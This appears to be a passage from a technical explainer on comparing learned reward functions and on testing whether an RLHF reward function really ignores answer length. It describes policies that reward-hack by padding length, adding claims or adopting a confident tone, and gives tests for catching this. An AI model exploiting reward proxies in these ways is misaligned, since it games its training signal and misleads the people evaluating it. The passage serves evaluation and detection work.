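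The distance between two reward functions also depends on which cases are compared. If one function rewards only length and the other only thoroughness, the distance is 0 on data where the two qualities always rise together and 0.71 where they are unrelated. It could approach 1 on the outputs of a policy that gains length by sacrificing thoroughness. EPIC samples states independently, so it may include steps that never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate.

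RLHF for language models usually penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β, so the policy moves further away. EPIC treats the original and doubled reward functions as identical, though the original might lead to a modest improvement and the doubled one to reward hacking.

### Testing a function that supposedly ignores length

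Suppose a developer's reward function adds up a verifier's scores for accuracy and clarity, and the developer says it ignores length. The formula has no term for length, but the verifier may give long answers higher scores. The developer takes 500 answers of 100 to 300 words and uses double rewriting to make a long and a short version of each.

If the long versions score 0.4 higher on average, the function predicts, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that people will choose them 60% of the time. The description is false unless the rewriter added useful content. The developer can check this by lengthening the answers with sentences that only repeat what they already say. If the reward still rises, the verifier is rewarding length or repetition.

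If the average difference is close to zero, the description may be right, or the function may favour long answers to some questions and short answers to others. The developer should therefore check each type of question separately. Even if no type shows an effect, the result applies only to the range of lengths tested. The test also doesn't measure whether people want the function to ignore length.

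The developer therefore trains a policy on the function and has people compare 500 of its answers with the starting model's. Each combination of results suggests something different:

| Length of the policy's answers | People prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer | Starting model | The function rewards length outside the tested range, or rewards something that takes up space, such as extra claims |
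| Much longer | Trained policy | The longer answers contain more of what people want |
| About the same | Starting model | The policy has exploited something other than length, such as a confident tone |
| About the same | Trained policy | No fault has appeared at this level of optimisation |

In the first case, the developer can shorten the policy's answers without removing any content and score them again. If the reward falls, the claim that the function ignores length is false for answers like these. If it stays the same, the claim may be true, but the function still leads to answers that people like less.

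The last row is the best result available, but it has limits. A serious fault that affects 1% of answers has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 of them. A stronger policy, or the same policy after more training, may exploit a weakness that this one did not, and searching a sample of responses cannot prove that there are no unlisted influences. The result also depends on the judgment of the people who took part. If they mistake confidence for accuracy, collecting more choices from them will only make the wrong result look more certain.
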